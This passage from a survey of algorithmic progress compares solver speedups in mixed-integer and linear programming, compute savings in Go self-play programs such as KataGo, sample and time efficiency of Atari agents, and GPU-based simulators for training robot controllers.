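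Koch and colleagues could not run the new solvers on the Pentium III, because no current versions work on such old computers. The factors of 9 and 50 therefore apply to the modern machine. They would probably be smaller on the old one, since the new solvers could use all eight cores while most of the old code could use only one. Koch and colleagues count the speedup from using more cores as an algorithmic gain, although it requires a multicore chip.

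The factor of 50 also covers only the 105 mixed-integer problems, out of 339, that both the old and the new solvers solved within 24 hours. MIPLIB 2017, a standard collection of 240 test problems, includes 149 that no old solver could solve within a day, even on the modern computer. The new solvers averaged 104 seconds on these (geometric mean). Dividing a day by 104 seconds gives a speedup of 830, which is a minimum because the old solvers would have needed more than a day.

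Any single speedup that includes these failures depends on the time limit. If a failed run counts as finishing at the limit, the speedup on MIPLIB 2017 is 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. Some benchmarks count a failed run as ten times the limit, which would raise the 335 to 1,647. Koch and colleagues instead report the 50 and the 149 separately.

More computing power would have helped the old solvers with few of the problems they failed to solve. Running them for 24 hours instead of 2, twelve times as much computing, solved only 14 more problems. In linear programming, by contrast, the old solvers finished every test problem that the new ones could, given enough time and memory, so a speedup ratio describes the progress in that field much better.

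Newer algorithms can also make less use of newer hardware. Most advances in mixed-integer programming shrink the search tree, and the new solvers finished 25 of the 339 problems without splitting them, compared with 2 for the old solvers. But extra cores help mainly by exploring many branches at once, so they help little when the tree has hardly any branches. Koch and colleagues write that hardware and algorithms therefore no longer reinforce each other as they once did.

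### Growth rates and problem size

In 2010, the US president's science advisers claimed that in many areas better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, point out that the evidence came only from linear solvers. To get a broader answer, they used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to identify 113 families of algorithms, one for each problem. They measured progress by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, n.

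Suppose an old method needs n steps and a new one needs log₂ n. With 4 items, the old method takes 4 steps and the new one takes 2, a twofold gain. With 16 items, they take 16 and 4, a fourfold gain. If a faster computer lets people move from 4 items to 16, the algorithmic gain doubles although neither program has changed. Sherry and Thompson calculate the gain for a real problem, finding the nearest neighbour of a point in a dataset, as 15-fold for a hundred inputs and about 4-million-fold for a hundred million.

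| Input size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

These figures are calculated from published growth rates, not measured in timed runs. They leave out constant factors, which mattered little in most of the algorithm families that Sherry and Thompson could check. Fast matrix multiplication is a well-known exception. Some methods from 1990 onwards have excellent growth rates, but their constants are so large that Sherry and Thompson know of no implementation.

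Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement even at large sizes. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) extended the survey to algorithms that accept a small error. Only about a fifth of its 118 problems benefited, and the gains were mostly either negligible or enormous. Changing the input size or the permitted error moved only around 10% of the problems to a different category of improvement.

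Sherry and Thompson do not count a method as an improvement if it spreads the same work over many processors or runs it on a GPU, and they also exclude approximate answers. Both exclusions make sense for counting steps, but they leave out the main recent change in linear programming.

### Linear programming on graphics chips

Two older methods dominate linear programming. The *simplex method* moves from corner to corner of the region allowed by the constraints, and each move depends on the one before. *Interior-point methods*, also called barrier methods, move through the inside of the region. They need fewer steps, but each step requires solving a large system of equations, usually by *factorising* a matrix, or splitting it into simpler ones. Much of this work is also sequential. As of 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used GPUs.

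*First-order methods* take many cheap steps and avoid factorisation. PDLP, which researchers first released in 2021 for ordinary processors, is built on one of these. In a simple form, the problem is to minimise cᵀx subject to Ax = b and x ≥ 0, where x holds the quantities, c their costs, and A and b the constraints. The method also keeps a price y for each constraint and repeats two updates:

x_new = max(0, x + η(Aᵀy − c))

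y_new = y + σ(b − A(2x_new − x))

Here η and σ are step sizes. The first update raises a quantity if its value at the current prices exceeds its cost. The second raises the price of a constraint that x does not yet meet. The term 2x_new − x extrapolates slightly past x_new. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (Lu and Yang, 2025) gives a small example in which the values spiral away from the solution without this extrapolation. PDLP adds refinements such as restarts, which make it converge much faster.

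Nearly all the work is multiplying A and its transpose by a vector. A is sparse, and each entry of the result can be calculated separately, so thousands of GPU cores can work at once. Lu and Yang timed this multiplication on 383 test problems and found that the GPU's speedup over a CPU grew with problem size, exceeding 100 times for larger problems. The speedup was much smaller for Cholesky factorisation, which interior-point methods commonly use, and did not grow consistently with size. For the average problem, which occupied about 5 MB, factorisation also needed another 481 MB of memory, compared with 1 MB for the multiplication. GPUs usually have much less memory than large CPU machines, so this can rule out factorisation on a GPU.

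Sparse multiplication is memory-bound, as in the roofline example, so PDLP should benefit much more from a GPU's fast memory than from its arithmetic speed.

The GPU version, cuPDLP, came out in November 2023. By the following April, NVIDIA and the developers of the solvers COPT, HiGHS and Xpress had all adopted the approach. The change required a suitable method as well as the chips. First-order methods for linear programming date back to the 1950s, but the early ones had to solve systems of equations or other hard subproblems at each step, so they would not have suited GPUs either.

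### Where the older methods still win

On medium-sized problems, simplex and interior-point methods remain ahead. *D-PDLP* (2026) compares solvers on a public benchmark set that Hans Mittelmann maintains, with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. COPT's simplex and barrier methods solved 50 problems. The single-GPU solver from *cuPDLPx* (2025) solved 46 and took 2.13 times as long as COPT on average. The D-PDLP solver, which can spread a problem over several GPUs, also solved 46 and took 1.86 times as long as COPT with four GPUs. The three extra GPUs cut the average time by only about an eighth. D-PDLP is designed for larger problems, and *D-PDLP* does not claim that it beats other solvers everywhere.

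A tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is also fairly loose. Under PDLP's usual stopping rule, a plan costing $1 million may be about $200 away from the solver's estimate of the lowest possible cost, compared with only 2 cents at 10⁻⁸. First-order methods have historically been slow to reach high accuracy. Lu and Tang (2026), in *H-PDLP*, test GPU solvers at both tolerances on an NVIDIA H100, and run the older methods on 16 AMD processor cores. They warn that equal tolerances don't necessarily mean equal accuracy, because solvers measure their errors differently. Gurobi's simplex method, for example, limits the absolute violation of each constraint, while the GPU solvers measure errors relative to the size of the numbers in the problem.

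The older methods are also better at detecting problems that have no solution. This matters in mixed-integer programming, where splitting a problem often produces parts that no choice of quantities can satisfy. The simplex method proves that a problem has no solution as a by-product of its ordinary steps. A basic first-order method never settles on an answer in such cases, though the way its successive estimates drift can reveal that none exists. Lu and Tang say that reliable detection is still difficult with existing GPU solvers of this type. They designed H-PDLP to fix this. They also assembled their own collection of 334 infeasible or unbounded problems, because the standard one contained only 29, all fairly small.

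## Go and Atari programs that learn by playing

Chess engines and logic solvers mostly follow rules that programmers wrote. The programs in this section learn to play from games they have to generate themselves, and learning takes far more computation than playing. A new method can reduce the number of games, the amount of arithmetic or the time needed, but it often reduces one by increasing another.

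### Self-play with tree search

A Go position allows roughly 250 moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and programmers never found a good formula for scoring positions. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. AlphaGo had learned partly from 30 million positions in human experts' games. A year later, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started from random play and used no human games.

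As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network with two outputs. For any position, it gives a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the chance of winning. *Monte Carlo tree search* uses these outputs to look ahead. It starts from the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search updates its estimates for the moves that led there. Each such pass is a *playout*. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the formula for his program KataGo, which works in the same way. At each point in the tree, the search picks the move with the highest value of

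V + 1.1 × P × √(playouts through all moves) ÷ (1 + N)

V is the average result the search has found for the move, P is the network's probability for it, and N is the number of playouts that have included it. The search therefore favours moves that have done well and moves that have a high P but few playouts.

The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone, so the program trains the network to imitate the search. It also trains the network to predict who won each game. AlphaZero, DeepMind's extension of the method to chess and shogi, used 800 playouts per move. At that rate, a 200-move game takes 160,000 network evaluations and yields one win or loss to learn from. Applying the rules of Go takes very little computation in comparison.

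### From 2,000 GPUs to 27

DeepMind trained one version of AlphaGo Zero for three days. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against it. Facebook then built ELF OpenGo, an open-source version of the same method, which beat professional players, according to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020). Wu gives these training costs:

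| Program | Chips | Time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 5,000 TPUs | several days | 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 V100 GPUs | 13–14 days | 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo | about 27 V100 GPUs | 19 days | 1.4 GPU-years |

KataGo used about one-fiftieth as much GPU time as ELF, on the same kind of chip. It was also slightly stronger, winning 239 of 400 games when both programs used 1,600 playouts per move and 254 of 400 when both had 7.5 seconds per move on a V100.

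Comparing KataGo with AlphaZero requires an assumption about how much work Google's TPUs did relative to V100s. If one TPU did as much work as one V100, AlphaZero's run used 29 times as much compute as KataGo's. The factor is 15 if a TPU did half as much work as a V100, and 59 if it did twice as much. These figures compare only the compute used, since Wu did not test KataGo against AlphaZero.

Wu also roughly estimated the arithmetic by counting the network evaluations in self-play and weighting each by the size of the network, to leave out differences in hardware and engineering. This too gave a factor of about 50, which suggests that KataGo did less arithmetic and did not just use its chips more fully.

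KataGo's developers later used much more computation to make it stronger. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes KataGo as the strongest public Go program then available and says that its latest networks had taken more than 15,000 V100-equivalent GPU-days to train. That is 29 times as much as the original run and more than half of what ELF used.

### What made KataGo cheaper

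Wu measured the effect of each change by training a version of KataGo without it for about two days. The factors below show how much longer each version took to reach the same strength.

| Change | Factor |
|---|---|
| Predicting the final score and who will own each point on the board | 1.65 |
| Letting the network combine information from the whole board | 1.60 |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55 |
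| Searching deeply on only a quarter of the moves | 1.37 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then removing most of these playouts from the training data | 1.25 |

KataGo searches deeply on only some moves because training the network's two outputs involves a tradeoff. Learning to pick moves requires deep searches, but learning to judge positions requires many finished games, and deeper searches leave less computation for playing games. For most of its run, KataGo used up to 1,000 playouts on a quarter of the moves and 200 on the rest, and recorded only the deep searches for training. The average is 400 playouts per move, so the same computation produces 2.5 times as many games as searching deeply on every move, with only 37.5% fewer deep searches.

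Predicting which player will own each point helps the network learn where on the board it misjudged the position. A win or loss alone gives little information about this.

The six factors multiply to about 9, well short of 50. Wu suspects that 9 is too low because some of the changes were still becoming more effective when the two-day tests ended. Three of the changes had little effect early in training, so their gains depend on the amount of compute. KataGo also started with a small network and enlarged it in stages. Generating all its training positions with the largest network would have taken roughly 1.7 times as much compute by Wu's measure. Wu attributes some of the remaining difference to infrastructure and implementation, but he lacked the resources to repeat ELF's run and check.

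ELF may also have used more compute than it needed. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) points out that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero improved very little late in training. If the same was true of ELF, which copied their method, a much shorter run might have produced a program nearly as strong, and KataGo's advantage over that run would have been smaller.

None of the six changes requires a particular kind of chip. The network still consists mainly of convolutions, which GPUs and TPUs handle well. The savings from the early, small networks depend more on hardware, because these networks can leave part of a large chip idle and so reduce time by less than they reduce arithmetic. The choice of game may matter more than the chip. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns that KataGo's mix of fast and deep searches is not necessarily the best use of compute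 in chess.

### Exchanging training for search

A developer can make a program stronger by training it longer or by letting it search more when it plays. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how the two trade off in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using one RTX 2080 Ti gaming GPU for each run. On the 9×9 board, he varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the search needed for the same strength by a factor of about 15, down to the minimum of one position per move.

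This trade is worthwhile only if the program plays enough. Suppose training takes T FLOP and all future search takes P. Ten times the training brings the total to 10T + P/15, which is less than T + P only if P exceeds about 9.6T. For one of Jones's smaller networks, *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) gives about 4.12 million FLOP per position searched, or 264 million for a 64-position search. If training took 10¹⁵ FLOP, the extra training would reduce total compute after about 36 million moves. The number of moves needed to save money rises if hardware for playing gets cheaper and falls if hardware for training does.

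Jones also found that in Hex, ten times as much training compute adds about 500 Elo, or 150 per doubling, until play is nearly perfect. An improvement worth 150 Elo would therefore equal one doubling of training compute on both slow and fast machines, at least within that range. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. In chess, however, each doubling of search adds less than the one before. Go is much larger than any of these games and may not follow the same curve as Hex.

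### Atari agents from DQN to MEME

The standard Atari benchmark consists of 57 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. Researchers usually express an agent's score as a percentage of a professional human tester's score. An agent normally repeats each action for four frames, so one step covers four frames.

DeepMind's DQN, from the mid-2010s, learns a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. Each update moves Q(s, a) closer to

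r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the possible next actions a′. The factor γ is slightly below 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. This is *Q-learning*, and it is often unstable with neural networks. Successive frames are very similar, and each update also changes the target for the next one. DQN therefore stores past experience in a *replay buffer* and learns from random samples of it. It calculates the targets with an older copy of the network, the *target network*.

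Rainbow (2017) combined six improvements to DQN. DQN and Rainbow normally trained on 200 million frames per game, or 39 days of play at the console's normal speed. They made one update for every four steps, a *replay ratio* of 0.25.

The next systems generated more frames to learn from. *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (2018) introduced Ape-X, in which many copies of the agent play at once and send their experience to a shared buffer, while a single learner updates the network. R2D2 added a network with a memory of earlier frames. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) reports that these distributed methods used five days of training per game and almost 40 billion frames. Ape-X needed more than 100 million frames to master Pong, the easiest game, which earlier methods could learn in a few million steps. Its designers accepted worse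 sample efficiency in return for faster data collection.

Agent57, which built on R2D2, was the first agent to beat the human benchmark in all 57 Atari games (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020, *Agent57*). It took 78 billion frames. Its successor, MEME, took 390 million, 200 times fewer (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022, *Human-level Atari 200x faster*).

The 200-fold figure compares the point at which each agent passed the human score in its last remaining game. In individual games, the reduction in frames ranged from 9-fold to 721-fold, with a median of 35. MEME's median score after 1 billion frames was 1,185% of human, while Agent57's was 1,933% after 90 billion. The 200-fold figure therefore doesn't measure how much training it would take to match Agent57's highest scores.

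MEME does more arithmetic per frame than Agent57. It reuses stored experience more often, and it trains all 32 of its strategies on all experience, whereas Agent57 trained only the strategy that had collected it. The increase per frame is probably much less than 200-fold, so MEME should save arithmetic as well as frames, though by a smaller factor.

### Human-level scores from two hours of play

The Atari 100k benchmark allows 100,000 steps, or just under two hours of play, in each of 26 games. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), EfficientZero reached a median human-normalized score of 116% under this limit. DQN had reached 96% on the same games with 500 times as many frames. EfficientZero learns a model of the game and chooses actions by tree search within that model, so it needs much more computation per frame than DQN does.

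BBF reached a similar level without a model or search. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, gave it a 15-layer network with layers four times the usual width and a replay ratio of 8, which is 32 times DQN's. When they widened the network of an earlier agent, SR-SPR, its scores soon stopped improving, so BBF also needed other changes, such as partly resetting the network at intervals to keep it from overfitting to its early experience. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists BBF as the best agent on this benchmark at the time, and *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) still treats it as a basis for further work.

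The table includes PQN, a faster agent described below. EfficientZero's time is a minimum, calculated from Schwarzer and colleagues' statement that BBF runs at least four times as fast.

| Agent | Frames per game | Hardware | Time per game | Hours per million frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 200 million | – | – | – |
| Rainbow | 200 million | – | 100 hours | 0.5 |
| R2D2 | almost 40 billion | distributed | 5 days | 0.003 |
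| Agent57 | 78 billion | distributed | – | – |
| EfficientZero | 400,000 | A100 GPU | at least 24 GPU-hours | at least 60 |
| MEME | 390 million | – | – | – |
| BBF | 400,000 | one A100 GPU | about 6 hours | 15 |
| PQN | 400 million | one A40 GPU, 32-core CPU | 2 hours | 0.005 |

BBF uses one five-hundredth as many frames as Rainbow but takes about 30 times as long on each. It still finishes sooner, though with a much lower score. PQN uses 1,000 times as many frames as BBF and finishes in a third of the time.

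*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) used published training curves to estimate how quickly the number of samples needed to reach a given score had fallen. On Atari, sample efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months. For simulated control tasks, the doubling time was 5 to 24 months when agents received exact measurements, such as joint angles, and 4 to 9 months when they had to learn from images. BBF roughly continues the Atari trend. Schwarzer and colleagues put its gain over Rainbow at 16-fold or more over five and a half years, which means a doubling at least every 17 months. These rates measure only samples, and some of the methods behind them may take longer to run.

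### Q-learning without a replay buffer

PQN, which Gallici and colleagues introduced, takes the opposite approach to BBF. It plays many copies of a game at once, learns from the new experience and then discards it. In the Atari tests, PQN collected 4,096 steps of experience at a time by playing 128 copies for 32 steps each. It used each step twice, in 64 updates, so its replay ratio was 1/64, one-sixteenth of Rainbow's.

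The parallel games partly replace the replay buffer, because at any moment they are in many different situations. PQN replaces the target network with *layer normalisation*, which rescales the values inside the network so that they cannot grow without limit. Without either, an update that raises Q for one situation can also raise it for the next, which raises the target, and the estimates can keep climbing. Gallici and colleagues proved that layer normalisation, combined with a small penalty on large weights, makes Q-learning converge if the network is wide enough. In practice, they needed the penalty only for an artificial problem designed to make Q-learning fail.

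The PQN paper compared PQN with Rainbow and PPO, a popular method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. Like PQN, PPO discards its experience after a few updates. The Atari-10 score comes from ten games that together predict the median score over all 57 games.

| Method | Frames | Hours | Updates | Atari-10 score | Median, 57 games | Games above human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
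| PPO | 200 million | 2.5 | 780,000 | 165% | – | – |
| PQN | 200 million | 1 | 780,000 | 191% | – | – |
| PQN | 400 million | 2 | 1.4 million | 243% | 245% | 40 |
| Rainbow | 200 million | 100 | 12.5 million | 239% | 230% | 43 |

PQN matched Rainbow's median score in one-fiftieth of the time, but with twice as many frames. It made about one-ninth as many updates, which explains much of the speedup. The remaining factor of five or six comes from completing each update, and the play that goes with it, faster. Better code and newer chips may explain some of this. Rainbow can also run many games in parallel, and *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) tests such a version. The factor of 50 also depends on the table's figure of 100 hours for Rainbow. Elsewhere, Gallici and colleagues say Rainbow takes around three days, which would make PQN 36 times faster.

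PQN's loss of sample efficiency can be larger. In a harder version of the benchmark, where the console sometimes repeats the previous action, PQN needed 800 million frames and almost five hours to overtake Rainbow.

The replay buffer slows training on a GPU. When Gallici and colleagues gave PQN a buffer of a million experiences, it reached the same final score but took about six times as long, probably because it had to keep fetching random entries from some 30 GB of memory. The Atari games ran on a 32-core CPU, while Craftax, a survival game written to run on a GPU, ran on the same chip as the learning. In Craftax, PQN scored 16.0% of the maximum and PPO 15.3%, in similar time.

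The simplest form of PQN is the original 1989 Q-learning algorithm with layer normalisation, run on many games in parallel. As with first-order methods in linear programming, new hardware helped make an old idea competitive. PQN can also learn from a few games at a time, but more slowly. Storing and reusing frames, as DQN does, made more sense on computers with only a few cores, where frames were scarce.

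### When game frames are cheap

In recent comparisons, the ranking of methods depends on whether researchers count frames or hours. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gave five methods 10 million frames per game. In Alien, PPO scored 320 and Rainbow 1,220, while two newer methods, MR.Q and DreamerV3, scored 2,834 and 4,838. PPO also came last in games such as Assault and Asterix.

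But PPO processes frames much faster. In *Deep SPI* (2025), a PPO run on Atari took about 17 minutes on an A40. The paper cites roughly 40 hours for SAC, which uses a replay buffer, to process the same number of frames on the more powerful A100. For DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, it cites about two days on an older V100. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) finds a similar pattern in simulated control, where PPO with 2,048 parallel environments often reaches high scores before SAC. SAC ran with its default settings there, so part of PPO's lead comes from the parallel setup.

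Under the formula for the compute used in reinforcement learning, reducing the number of steps saves less when each step takes less compute. BBF makes about 800,000 updates in its 100,000 steps, and PQN makes 780,000 in 200 million frames. PQN still finishes in one hour, while BBF takes six, because each PQN update takes less compute and fast simulation adds little time. On hardware with such fast simulation, BBF's use of fewer frames no longer saves time.

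KataGo's efficiency gain is different because a faster simulator would hardly affect it. Nearly all the computation in a self-play game goes into evaluating positions with the network, so fewer games or playouts mean less arithmetic. Faster chips speed up that arithmetic for both ELF and KataGo, so the ratio between them should stay roughly the same.

BBF regains its advantage if frames arrive slowly. If they came from real consoles at 60 a second, BBF would collect its 400,000 frames in under two hours on one console and finish the whole run in about eight hours at most. PQN would take 77 days to collect its 400 million frames on one console, or 14 and a half hours on 128. PQN would end with a higher score, but a laboratory using robots instead of consoles might not be able to afford 128 of them.

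## Robot control learned in simulators that run on graphics chips

A robot's controller reads measurements such as joint angles many times a second and sends commands to each motor. Researchers usually train controllers in a physics simulator, because a real robot that learns by trial and error can fall over and break. Graphics chips let a single machine simulate hundreds of times more steps in the same amount of time, and this has changed which learning methods train a controller fastest.

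### Discarding experience or storing it

A robot's *policy* is the network that chooses its actions. PPO is an *on-policy* method, meaning it learns only from what the current policy has just done. It runs the policy for a short time, makes the actions that turned out well more likely, and limits how far each round can change the policy. It then discards the data because they came from the old policy. PPO could in principle reuse old actions by weighting them according to how likely the new policy is to choose them, but Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *FlashSAC* that these weights vary too much to be practical for robots with many joints.

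*Off-policy* methods such as SAC and TD3 store experience in a replay buffer, as DQN does, and learn from it repeatedly. DQN can compare the Q-values of a few joystick actions, but a robot hand with 20 motors has infinitely many possible actions. SAC and TD3 therefore train a *critic*, which estimates Q, and a policy that learns to output actions the critic rates highly. TD3 explores by adding random noise to the actions. SAC gives the policy a bonus for being unpredictable, and its critic learns to predict

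r + γ × [min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)) − α log π(a′ | s′)]

As in DQN, r is the reward, s′ the next situation and γ the weight on later rewards. The current policy chooses the action a′ in s′, and π(a′ | s′) is the probability density of that action. The last term is the bonus, which is larger for less likely actions, and α sets its size. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, which makes it less likely to overrate an action. Since a′ comes from the current policy, SAC can learn from rewards and situations recorded under any earlier policy.

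Reusing data takes many updates, and each update relies on the critic's own estimates, so errors can build up. Reuse was still worthwhile when simulators ran on CPUs, because they produced data slowly. In *Brax*, Freeman, Frey and colleagues put the typical simulation speed of Ant, a simple four-legged robot, at thousands of steps per second on one CPU thread. When Kim and colleagues tested 40 tasks with a single simulated robot on a CPU, PPO did particularly badly.

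Laboratories could also add processors. *Isaac Gym* (Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI used 6,144 CPU cores and eight V100 GPUs to train a robot hand to turn a cube, and almost 30,000 cores for a later project with a Rubik's Cube.

### Thousands of robots on one chip

In 2021, NVIDIA's Isaac Gym and Google's Brax moved the physics simulation onto the chip that trains the network. Freeman and Frey (2021), in *Speeding Up Reinforcement Learning with a New Physics Simulation Engine*, explain that fetching experience from another machine in a data centre takes more than 10,000 nanoseconds, while fetching it on the same chip takes less than one. Packaging the data to send it between machines also took more computation than running the simulation and updating the network.

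Accelerator chips work best when they perform the same operation on many robots at once, but physics code often requires different calculations for different situations, such as when a foot is touching the ground and when it is in the air. Brax often replaces the two calculations with a single smooth formula. Sometimes it does both for every robot and keeps the result that applies, which wastes arithmetic but lets all the robots advance together.

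On one A100 GPU, Isaac Gym simulated up to 700,000 steps per second for Ant, 200,000 for a humanoid and 150,000 for the Shadow Hand, a robot hand with five fingers. Brax reached millions of steps per second for Ant on one chip and hundreds of millions on 64 of Google's TPUs. The Brax and MuJoCo teams at Google later began working together. MuJoCo 3, a newer version of a widely used CPU simulator, can also run millions of steps per second on accelerator chips, according to The Robot Report.

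| Task | Earlier hardware | Time | Newer hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand turns cube, simple network | 6,144 CPU cores, 8 V100s | 30 hours | one A100 | under 1 hour |
| Hand turns cube, network with memory | 6,144 CPU cores, 8 V100s | 17 hours | one A100 | just under 6 hours |
| Animated humanoid copies human motion | 16 CPU cores | 30 hours | one A100 | 6 minutes |
| Ant runs | CPU simulator, GPU learner | 3 hours | one TPU or GPU | 10 seconds |

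These times do not isolate the effect of the hardware. For the cube, Makoviychuk and colleagues used a different reward from OpenAI's, left out some of the random disturbances and did not test the trained controller on a real hand. OpenAI also published only one training run, while the table gives the average of five runs on the A100. The fastest of the five runs with memory took 2.5 hours.

Google's blog post gives a baseline of 3 hours for Ant, but its paper gives close to half an hour, so the speedup is about 1,080-fold or 180-fold. Part of that speedup comes from software, since Freeman and Frey report that Brax was more than ten times as fast as the standard set-up even on a CPU alone.

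Adding simulated robots has diminishing returns. When Makoviychuk and colleagues increased the number of simulated Ants from 256 to 8,192, the time to reach a high score fell from 1,000 seconds to 100. Doubling that number did not reduce the time further, because they shortened each robot's run between updates to keep the total experience the same.

Faster simulation shortens training much more for PPO than for SAC. Freeman and colleagues found that PPO spent 75% of its time on simulation when training Ant in Brax. SAC spent 12% on simulation, 10% on the replay buffer and 78% on updates. At those proportions, doubling the simulator's speed would cut PPO's training time by 37.5% and SAC's by only 6%.

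### How a faster simulator can reverse the ranking

Training time in reinforcement learning is the time for simulation plus the time for updates. In an invented example, method A reuses its experience and needs 1 million steps, with updates that take 1 millisecond per step. Method B needs 20 million steps, but its updates take only 0.02 milliseconds per step.

| Simulator speed | Method A | Method B |
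|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps per second | 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 s | 20,000 + 400 = 20,400 s |
| 1 million steps per second | 1 + 1,000 = 1,001 s | 20 + 400 = 420 s |

Method A is ten times as fast as method B on the slow simulator, but B is more than twice as fast as A on the fast one, even though A needs one-twentieth as many steps on both. The two methods take the same time at about 32,000 steps per second. Training for the animated humanoid in the earlier table went from below that speed to above it when it moved from CPU cores to the A100. It took about 39 million steps, which works out to roughly 360 per second on 16 CPU cores and 108,000 per second on the A100.

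PPO, which resembles method B, became the standard choice for simulators that run on GPUs. But A can regain its lead if someone makes its updates faster. Suppose a new version of A needs twice as many steps, 2 million, but its updates take only 0.1 milliseconds per step. It would take 202 seconds on the fast simulator, less than half of B's time, and 2,200 seconds on the slow one, slightly longer than the original A.

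### Off-policy methods catch up

In *Parallel Q-Learning*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) adapted DDPG, the off-policy predecessor of TD3, to thousands of simulated robots. Their method, PQL, collects experience, trains the critic and trains the policy in three processes that run at the same time. PPO cannot easily do this because it needs fresh experience from the latest policy before each update.

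PQL also varies the amount of random noise from robot to robot, so some explore more than others. This worked at least as well as the best single noise level. By default, PQL simulates 4,096 robots and makes eight critic updates each time they all take a step. Each update uses 8,192 stored steps, so PQL uses each step about 16 times on average. Li and colleagues thought the robots might overwrite the replay buffer too quickly, since it holds only 5 million steps, or about 1,200 per robot. But this was enough, probably because so many robots produce varied experience.

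PQL learned fastest on five of six Isaac Gym tasks in a comparison with PPO, SAC and DDPG. On a harder task, where a robot hand had to turn hundreds of different objects, PQL reached a 70% success rate in about 200 minutes, roughly three times as fast as PPO.

*FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) showed that separate processes were not necessary. It combined TD3 with parallel simulation, very large batches and a critic that predicts a range of possible returns instead of a single average. On one A100, FastTD3 solved a range of HumanoidBench's simulated humanoid tasks in under three hours. Earlier algorithms had failed many HumanoidBench tasks after 48 hours. FastTD3 also took less time than PPO to train humanoids to walk, especially on rough ground.

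Later in 2025, *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza et al.) improved FastTD3 and FastSAC, a version of SAC. Both methods trained humanoids to walk on rough ground despite random pushes in 15 minutes on one RTX 4090, much faster than PPO. When trained to copy human movements such as dances, using 16,384 simulated robots on four L40S GPUs, both methods matched or outperformed PPO.

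FlashSAC, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2026, makes fewer updates but uses a network of 2.5 million parameters, compared with about 0.2 million in FastTD3 and FastSAC. It limits the size of the network's weights and internal signals to keep the larger critic stable. To explore, it often repeats the same random noise for several steps, which produces more purposeful movements than drawing new noise at every step. FlashSAC trained a humanoid to walk on flat ground in about 20 minutes, while PPO took about 3 hours. Learning to climb stairs took about 4 hours with FlashSAC and nearly 20 with PPO. Both comparisons used the trained policies on a real robot.

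| Method | Simulated robots | Batch size | Updates per new steps | GPU | Reported time against PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PQL | 4,096 | 8,192 | 8 per 4,096 | RTX 3090 | one-third, turning objects |
| FastTD3 | 128–4,096 | 32,768 | 2–8 per 128–4,096 | A100 | less, walking |
| FastSAC | thousands | up to about 8,000 | – | RTX 4090 | less, walking |
| FlashSAC | 1,024 | 2,048 | 2 per 1,024 | RTX 5090 | one-ninth, flat ground; one-fifth, stairs |

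The factors in the last column come from different tasks and chips, so they can't be used to rank the four methods. Each method's designers also ran the comparison with PPO themselves. Kim and colleagues used one configuration of FlashSAC for almost every task but tuned PPO for each one, which makes their result more convincing. On simpler robots, such as four-legged machines and arms with grippers, FlashSAC was only slightly better than PPO.

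A robot may also score well but move badly. In the FastTD3 experiments, Seo and colleagues found that a reward that produced a natural walk with PPO led to abrupt arm swings with FastTD3. They added stronger penalties, which fixed the walk for FastTD3, but PPO trained slowly with those penalties and produced a slow walk. Comparing the methods' training times with the same reward can therefore be unfair to either one.

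### How much reuse is worth paying for

FlashSAC is fast on GPUs because it reuses each stored step much less than off-policy methods traditionally did. It makes two updates of 2,048 stored steps for every 1,024 new ones, so it uses each step about four times. For the CPU tasks with a single robot, Kim and colleagues set it to make one update of 512 stored steps for every new step, which uses each step about 512 times. Doing far more computation on each step makes sense there because simulation is slow.

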